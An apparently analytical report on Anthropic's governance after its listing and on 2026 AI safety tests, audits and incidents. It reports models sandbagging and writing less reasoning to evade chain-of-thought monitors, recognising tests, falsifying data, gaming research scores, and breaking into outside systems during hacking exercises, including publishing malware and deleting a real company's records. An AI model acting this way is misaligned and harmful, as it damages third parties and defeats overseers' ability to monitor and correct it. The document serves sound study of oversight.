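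Anthropic tells investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if this hurts shareholders in the near term (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* summarises the passage). This is useful because shareholders would struggle to claim later that nobody had warned them. But on Zvi's reading, Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. The postponed training run suggests that Anthropic will do slightly more than that on its own. On the day of the listing, Amodei went further and promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary", whatever the business or political pressure.

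The passages hardest to reconcile with that promise concern AI systems that develop better AI systems. Zvi identifies this process, "closing the loop", as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. Yet Amodei had publicly given the same process as a reason to slow down. Both statements may be true, but then a careful company would face the most commercial pressure to continue the work it most needs to be able to stop.

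### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Delaware law gives directors wide freedom in striking this balance. They meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and avoid a decision that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Directors who delayed a model for safety reasons would easily meet this standard, but so would most directors who released it. The general public also has no legal right to enforce the mission. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings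 Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

The votes depend on five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes certain directors | No |
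| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's public benefit fund | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |

Any four of the seven co-founders can decide how to vote the Class F share. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the votes of public shareholders. Anthropic can't dilute the share by issuing more stock, and it expires once the group has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days. Anthropic's leaders had no extra voting power before the offering, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

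Public shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to put profit first, which removes one of the main ways investors might capture it, but they also can't force it to be careful. Whether this makes the company safer depends on the co-founders, who could change their minds or come to want growth as much as any shareholder does.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to be a check on Anthropic's investors. Anthropic created it in 2023 as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones for one-year terms. The four current members are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None is known for AI safety research, and Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like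 a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. They could still recognise a reckless decision, but they would probably depend on others to tell them that a technical safety argument was weak.

The Trust cannot order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. It acts through the seven-member board, in which it elects a majority. That majority is less solid than it sounds:

- The Trust elects three directors by itself.
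- Other shareholders elect three, and the co-founders' 50.1% decides those elections.
- The Trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the co-founders are expected to control.

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts Anthropic because the Trust can, on paper, elect most of the board. The exemption helps the co-founders control a committee that can block the Trust's fourth choice for the board.

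Before the listing, the Trust had more power, at least on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a charter under which the Trust elected four of the seven directors. In early October, one of those four seats had been empty since May, and the chief executive could break ties. By leaving the seat vacant, the Trust was giving up much of the influence the charter allowed it.

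Large supermajorities of shareholders can also change the Trust without its consent, as Anthropic disclosed in 2023. Zvi reads the prospectus as letting the co-founders and employees together overrule the Trust. This could be a sensible precaution against trustees who behave irresponsibly. But it means the Trust is a weaker check on a united company than on outside investors, and the staff of a company about to release a profitable model may well be united.

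### OpenAI

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it added a profit-making arm to raise money and capped investors' returns. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation. Microsoft had about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest.

The Foundation's power comes mainly from its right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, attached conditions to the restructuring. The company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release.

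On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation looks more significant than Anthropic's duty to the public, though Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called that duty "a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation". OpenAI's operating company has the same legal form as Anthropic, and its directors face a stricter rule on safety. A named committee at OpenAI can stop a release directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade or replace directors. Attorneys general can also enforce promises made on a charity's behalf without owning shares.

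The foundation is unlikely to overrule the company's board, because nearly the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect. OpenAI's history also shows that formal authority may not be enough to enforce a decision. In November 2023 its nonprofit board fired Altman, saying that he hadn't been "consistently candid". Staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls the episode in *As Anthropic Goes Public* to ask who at Anthropic could really say no.

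OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but it couldn't run the company without its staff. Employees who own stock have a reason to resist a decision that would destroy its value. Anthropic's listing adds to this concern, since its non-founder employees can now sell some of their shares on an open market and see each day what the rest are worth. A chief executive who wants a delay is in a much better position to bring one about than a board that tries to impose it on him.

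### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation with no public benefit in its charter. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and its leaders spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but the talks failed in 2021. Demis Hassabis reports to the company's management. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes, so outside investors have no more control there than at Anthropic.

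Alphabet has less legal protection for caution but also less financial need to hurry. Advertising brings in most of its revenue, so it could postpone a model and still pay the rent on its data centres. But a rival's chatbot could draw people away from its search engine, which threatens the whole company. Alphabet also profits from Anthropic's growth. Its stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, and Anthropic has promised to pay it at least $121.3 billion for computing power. Anthropic warned in its September draft that the incentives of Google, Amazon and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

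### A delay that costs a quarter's growth

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready but finds a worrying result and delays the release. Revenue then stays at the third-quarter level of $17 billion for another three months instead of growing by 47% again. The delay costs the company about $8 billion in revenue that quarter, and more afterwards if it remains a quarter behind.

Anthropic could afford this. Its cash at the end of September, plus what it raised in November, comes to about $237 billion, more than three times the commitments due over the following year. The interest rate on the Broadcom notes might rise, and some customers might leave. The five largest customers brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing one or two would hurt. But a single quarter wouldn't threaten the company's survival.

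| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order the delay? | Amodei or a majority of the board | Altman, the board or the Foundation's safety committee | Hassabis, if Alphabet's management agrees, or Alphabet's management or board |
| Who could overrule it? | A majority of the board | The board, unless the safety committee ordered it; the Foundation could replace directors | Alphabet's management or board; Page and Brin could replace directors |
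| Who could sue over the balance between profit and mission? | Shareholders with at least $2 million of stock | Shareholders with at least 2% of the stock | Nobody, because Alphabet has no such legal duty |

If Amodei ordered the delay at Anthropic, the directors could overrule him, but public shareholders couldn't. The three directors whom the co-founders effectively choose would probably support him, and the Trust's directors would have little reason to object. If Amodei wanted to release the model and the Trust wanted to wait, the result would be much less certain. The Trust's three directors would need a fourth vote, most likely from the director whom both sides must approve. The Trust could replace its own directors if they refused to support a delay, but that takes time, and the co-founders could seek employees' support to override it.

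Lawsuits would probably fail. Delaware lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue over how its directors balance competing interests only if they hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, stock worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price, the listing lowered this threshold from about $22 billion of stock to $2 million, or roughly 24,000 shares. An angry investor could meet it, as could an advocacy group that wanted to accuse the directors of neglecting the public, but both would face the same test, which is lenient towards directors. Shareholders could also claim that Anthropic had misled them, but the prospectus's warning about delays would make this difficult. People who don't own shares have to rely on other laws. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and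 other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

Anthropic's leaders can therefore delay a model for three months. Neither the law nor shareholders would stop them, and the company has enough revenue to afford it. If they fail to delay when the evidence calls for it, they won't be able to blame investors. But their freedom to delay is almost no evidence that they will, because a company with the same charter, voting arrangements and cash could still release the model on schedule.

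If a delay had no end in sight, Anthropic's revenue would probably fall as customers moved to better models, while its payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft continued. The employees' shares would lose much of their value, and the co-founders would have to resist pressure from their own staff as well as from suppliers. Anthropic's commercial success has made short delays easier but a permanent stop harder, and the company must be able to stop permanently to keep its promise to stop if it can't build AI safely.

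## Safety tests and incidents

A company can keep a promise to stop only if it can tell when to stop. It judges this mainly with capability tests, which measure what a model can do, and alignment tests, which measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Neither measures the risk of a catastrophe directly, so the company has to infer the risk from the scores, and that inference can be wrong even if the scores are accurate.

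### From a score to a release decision

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI can't test this directly, so it chose to test hands-on laboratory skill, especially the ability to fix experiments that go wrong, because it judged that lacking this skill would stop most novices. It gave Astra four tests of the skill and compared its scores with those of experts. Astra beat the threshold on three, so OpenAI treated it as High and applied the matching safeguards.

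The Critical level covers models that could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. In the tests for this level, Astra had to predict the results of laboratory experiments on proteins and viruses. It fell short of the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that Astra didn't need Critical safeguards for biology.

Wrongly concluding that Astra is not Critical would be much worse than wrongly concluding that it is High. If Astra isn't High, some users face unnecessary restrictions, but if it is Critical, OpenAI has released it without the protection it needs. The conclusion that it is not Critical also has weaker support, because it rests on low scores. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since better prompts, more time or further training might bring out more ability.

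Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, and refusals make it harder. On one 60-question test, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if OpenAI counted refusals as correct. The threshold was 80%, so whether Astra reached it depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. For most of the Critical tests, OpenAI also used a version of Astra that it had trained to help without the usual refusals, and this version did little better.

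A model that failed tests on purpose would be harder to correct for. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of those made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming when nobody had asked it to, though the test doesn't show that Astra does this.

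Outside testers can help with elicitation if they have enough time. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days with Astra before its release. According to the standard that several evaluators have adopted, testers often need at least 20.

Tests also become less informative over time. A test is saturated when models score so highly that it no longer separates them, and OpenAI thinks this may have happened to two of the three High tests that Astra passed. Astra also scored 100% on a public hacking benchmark, and OpenAI suspects this was partly because it remembered old security flaws from its training. A saturated test can still trigger safeguards, but it can't show how far past the threshold a model has gone. Developers therefore need harder tests, which have less of a track record. OpenAI is retiring one of its earlier Critical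 tests partly because a label in the test files had let some interim versions of a model work out how many answers were correct.

Finally, the thresholds rest on judgement. OpenAI set three of the four Critical thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that this was difficult. On the fourth test, Astra scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. If OpenAI had chosen 0.50, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have crossed it. Nobody can check such a threshold against experience, because there is no known case of a model helping an expert create a new pathogen. OpenAI has little alternative to judgement here, but a score just below a threshold is not a measured margin of safety.

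### Whether Astra is better aligned than its predecessor

OpenAI's most important alignment claim about Astra is that it is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the evidence comes from a simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work, had each model complete the last step, and used another AI model to imitate the software tools' responses. A monitor rated the behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

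The uneven split is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models were equally prone to misbehave and the flags were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

A difference in what the monitor could see is harder to rule out. OpenAI identified misalignment by judging the models' written reasoning, and it reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Suppose the monitor caught 90% of the serious misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, so that 73 flags represent about 81 real cases. Astra would have behaved just as badly if the monitor had caught only 42% of Astra's cases. A gap that large seems unlikely for destructive acts, which OpenAI's other tests suggest are usually obvious from the actions alone, but it is more plausible for subtle deception.

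Astra may also have behaved well because it recognised the test. Its reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This result is reassuring, but it can't exclude cases in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

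Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran into the same problem. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning included references to being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence that Astra was aligned or misaligned.

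Two tests of behaviour in difficult hacking exercises gave very different impressions of Astra. OpenAI planted an off-limits shortcut near some very hard problems. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55% of runs, and Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used simulated exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, and AISI couldn't tell how much this affected its actions. OpenAI's system card gives no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's test, so it doesn't show which model behaves better there.

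OpenAI's claim therefore has good support for coding work like its own employees', but less for hacking exercises, where its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative about untested settings, and the two hacking tests support his view.

### Written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

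Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use monitors to read it, hoping to catch intentions that the models' actions don't reveal. Gizmodo notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this method valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is mostly because Astra writes shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. It also needs written reasoning less. AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve only those that take a person under four minutes. The estimate for Astra may be too high if it had seen some of the problems in training.

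Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave the models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. At moderate reasoning lengths, Astra complied 61% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16%. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning. Astra wrote less reasoning, though nobody had asked it to hide anything, and the monitor caught fewer of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught them all.

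OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside innocent text. When Astra had to solve hard maths problems secretly during a coding task, a monitor with full access always noticed. So for now, the danger is mostly limited to misbehaviour that needs little written reasoning. However, AISI estimates that Astra can solve problems almost nine times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could when neither writes anything down.

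OpenAI released Astra anyway, because most of the worrying results came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It also regards alignment as the main safeguard and monitoring as an extra layer. But OpenAI judges a model's alignment partly by reading its reasoning. If that reasoning becomes less informative, both safeguards weaken together, and this kind of shared weakness makes stacked safeguards much less reliable than they look.

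OpenAI promises not to accept further decline beyond a limit, which it didn't specify, unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its processing without writing anything down. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Experts interviewed by Fortune worried more about the precedent, since rivals might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

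### Automated alignment research

If models keep getting harder to monitor, safety research has to move faster, and several developers hope that AI systems will do much of it. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether models could help alignment keep up with capabilities. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave a partial answer that August in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking.

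Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train a small model for about 30 minutes, receive a score from a separate program, compare results with the other agents, and try again. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

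A model that improves from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives lower scores to uneven results. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores 30%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give, and a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. This comparison favors the agents, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

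The study rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but its check could detect only large losses. The winning methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by around ten points in half of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but drops in all ten cases suggest a real effect. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None of these attempts produced a winning method, but the monitor may have missed others.

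A smaller experiment came closer to the developers' plan. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the model to 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but aligning a slightly more capable model is much easier than aligning a far more capable one.

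Automated researchers are limited mainly by their need for something to measure. People had already discovered all ten failures and built tests for them. Open-ended research also requires judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that a model Anthropic tested agreed with experienced researchers about safety research proposals in only 60% of cases. The August study is good evidence that AI can help fix failures people know how to measure, but much weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought to test for, some of which were discovered in 2026.

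### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to outside systems in three incidents, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth, from January, while collecting transcripts for METR. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

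In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's and deleted some of the company's records. AISI reported another incident from its own testing of Mythos 5.

Anthropic at first described the three July incidents as closer to operational failures, and said that Claude appeared to have thought its targets were part of a simulation. It based the second claim on what the models had written in their reasoning. In a later assessment, Anthropic tested this explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and changing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, unless the proof was unambiguous.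 Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system.

Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning that favoured whatever conclusion let the model continue. It also admits that its claims about what Claude believed were too strong because they were based on what Claude said.

Anthropic's system cards had already described milder forms of both faults. Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview had gone looking for users' credentials. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that both lacked a permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether its setting was real. Its tests therefore couldn't show that the faults were minor in hacking exercises, though a reader of the cards could reasonably have concluded that they were worrying but minor.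 Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

The assessment also supports OpenAI's worries about monitoring. Anthropic checked which of its newer safeguards would have caught the three July incidents. Live monitors that can block actions reliably caught the incidents, but monitors that read the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's claims about a simulation misled them too.

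### Failure or correction

These incidents fit two opposite interpretations. One is that a developer that can't keep a model inside a test has no good reason to expect that it can control a more capable one. The other is that learning step by step is working as intended, because developers found faults while the damage was small, admitted them and began to fix them.

There is some evidence of improvement. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in roughly 30%. But after such a public failure, almost any developer would repair its systems, so the repairs do little to separate the two accounts. Other observations would do more:

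| Measure | Favours correction | Favours failure | Record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Newer models cause harm less often when they have the chance, including in tests the developer didn't design. | The rate stays level or rises as models improve. | Mixed: lower in the developers' own tests, but Astra still attacked outside targets in AISI's. |
| Severity | Models stop when they see that a target is real. | Models continue, hide their actions or pursue aims of their own. | Mixed: Anthropic found no concealment or separate aims, but Opus 4.7 attacked a company it recognised as real. |
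| Delay | The developer's own monitors stop the model within hours. | A victim notices first, or the developer takes weeks. | Poor: a week at OpenAI, and about seven months for Anthropic's January incident. |
| First account | Later investigation confirms it or finds it too harsh. | Later investigation finds it too favourable to the company. | Poor at Anthropic. |

The frequency of incidents is easy to misread. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,000, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 500 similar runs would have a 98% chance of finding none. But Mythos 5 caused harm in most runs of the recreated exercise, so the behaviour was rare mainly because the situation that led to it was rare. The number of incidents can also rise while models improve, because companies run more agents. A developer that reports no incidents may not have searched for them, whereas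 Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million transcripts.

The developers' best argument is that the incidents were limited in severity. Claude stayed focused on the exercises it had been given, and Mallen told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. However, luck also played a part. One of Anthropic's internal models stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but it usually continued when researchers reran the same situation.

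The delays are the strongest evidence against the plans as they stood in July. Anthropic's harmful runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a search weeks later could only explain the damage. Both companies have since expanded their live monitoring, and Kumari reports that OpenAI has tested its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents. But in September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access. The correction account will look much stronger if the companies' own monitors stop the next few such attempts within hours, and it will be very hard to defend if another victim has to tell a developer what its models have done.

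## What outside reviewers and staff report from inside

The public learned most of what it knows about the 2026 break-ins from the companies whose models carried them out. Outside reviewers and employees can check such accounts against records the public never sees. Their reports are stronger evidence when they chose what to examine and the company couldn't edit what they wrote.

### Degrees of access

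A reviewer can still learn something from public documents alone. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much AI increases an Anthropic researcher's output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If each line of code was worth as much as before, all of Kwa's economic models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. AI may write longer or less useful code than people do, and nobody can check that without seeing the code or talking to the people who use it.

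An unredacted report gives reviewers more evidence, but only what the company chose to include. In early 2026, Anthropic shared its unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and a 3 March revision, then published both reviews with a list of the differences so readers could see how its opinion had changed.

Some outside reviewers can test unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR has since examined internal data at Anthropic, interviewed its staff and placed a team in its offices.

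| Access | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Anyone can check the reasoning. | The company decides what to publish. |
| Unredacted reports | The reviewer sees the company's whole argument. | The company chose the evidence in it. |
| Internal data and interviews | The reviewer can look for evidence the company left out. | The company may redact what the reviewer found. |
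| A standing presence | The reviewer can follow decisions as people make them. | The reviewer has too little time, or becomes too close to the staff. |

Reviewers nearly always work by invitation. The only evaluations METR lists as having no company involvement are of DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model can end a review by withdrawing access, so a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism.

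### A weak argument for a correct conclusion

METR criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It relied on its own tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of how its staff used the model. Much of this evidence wasn't public.

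In its review of 8 May, METR judged that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

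A small survey can miss a minority view. Suppose a company asks 15 researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and all of them say no. That result would still occur about 5% of the time if 18% of the company's researchers thought it could. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey than in a large one.

METR objected to the argument on the more basic ground that Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research, although AI could make research much faster, and therefore more dangerous, well before that.

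METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for reasons that Anthropic hadn't given. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. That is the most useful finding, because a company that reaches the right answer by a weak argument may use the same argument for a later model whose risk isn't very low.

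METR then reviewed planned changes to the report and expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public version. It still recommended that readers use its original review, which covered the report as METR first received it. That seems right, because a corrected report shows how well Anthropic can reason with outside help, and METR won't review every decision the company makes. METR also noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it hadn't assessed whether Anthropic was right to keep so much of the evidence private.

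### Measuring AI research acceleration

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to try to measure AI research acceleration, an effect that METR thought Anthropic had overlooked. AI research acceleration is the degree to which AI systems speed up the development of further AI systems. If it is large, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has had time to prepare safeguards. METR staff published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

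Anthropic gave METR most of the data it asked for. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's list, which includes:

- test scores for unreleased models
- figures on training compute and on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms
- the amount of code that staff and AI systems produced
- spending on AI agents
- internal surveys and documents about research that AI did on its own
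- about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed beforehand

Anthropic refused a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive. It also let METR meet often with the two employees who knew most about measuring acceleration. These employees collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work. METR couldn't have done the study without such help, but its view of the evidence therefore depended partly on employees of the company it was assessing.

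The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number so that people can compare models given different tests. METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Based on everything it saw, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which doesn't cover the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

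METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR credited about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and AI's share grew later. People were still in charge and mostly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

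Unreleased models made a large difference to the result. Anthropic had trained three more of them by October, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 without the newest models. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that there was one big jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but the internal models made that hard to believe.

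The result is also more credible because METR didn't expect it, and so is less likely to have found it by looking for it. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely because of diminishing returns and the need for ever more compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The METR team still disagreed considerably, and "about twice" was the view of most of the people who worked on the project.

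METR gave reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress at messier work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later rate look fast. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects have grown.

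Model 2 may be an example of the index understating progress. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August report, that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the index, about a month's progress. It did much better on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic built it for internal use, so it may lack general skills that raise a model's index score but do little for research.

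METR also looked for anything likely to stop the acceleration in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of compute for experiments, and found no strong evidence of such a bottleneck. It wasn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of several possible bottlenecks had changed as it received more information. Readers can't judge the finding for themselves, because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

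### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates than METR did. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, people using Mythos 5 had reported about half that. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers.

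Even if every answer were correct, Anthropic wouldn't be progressing 12 times as fast. Suppose a researcher spends half their time on tasks that AI makes 12 times faster and half on things AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to run. A project that used to take ten days would take about 5.4, which is less than twice as fast. Colleagues also compete for the same chips, so a company with far more ideas may not be able to test many more of them.

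Other surveys give lower numbers. METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work in early 2026, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff had better models and were probably more skilled at using them, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. METR's conclusion that interviews and surveys were "consistent with" a doubling is therefore modest. The interviews and surveys support the claim that AI helps a lot, but they can't show how much.

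### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic had described the acceleration more cautiously. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't believe the research was yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. In September, the Opus 5.5 system card put the speedup at a factor of 1.5 or more and found no sustained doubling due to AI.

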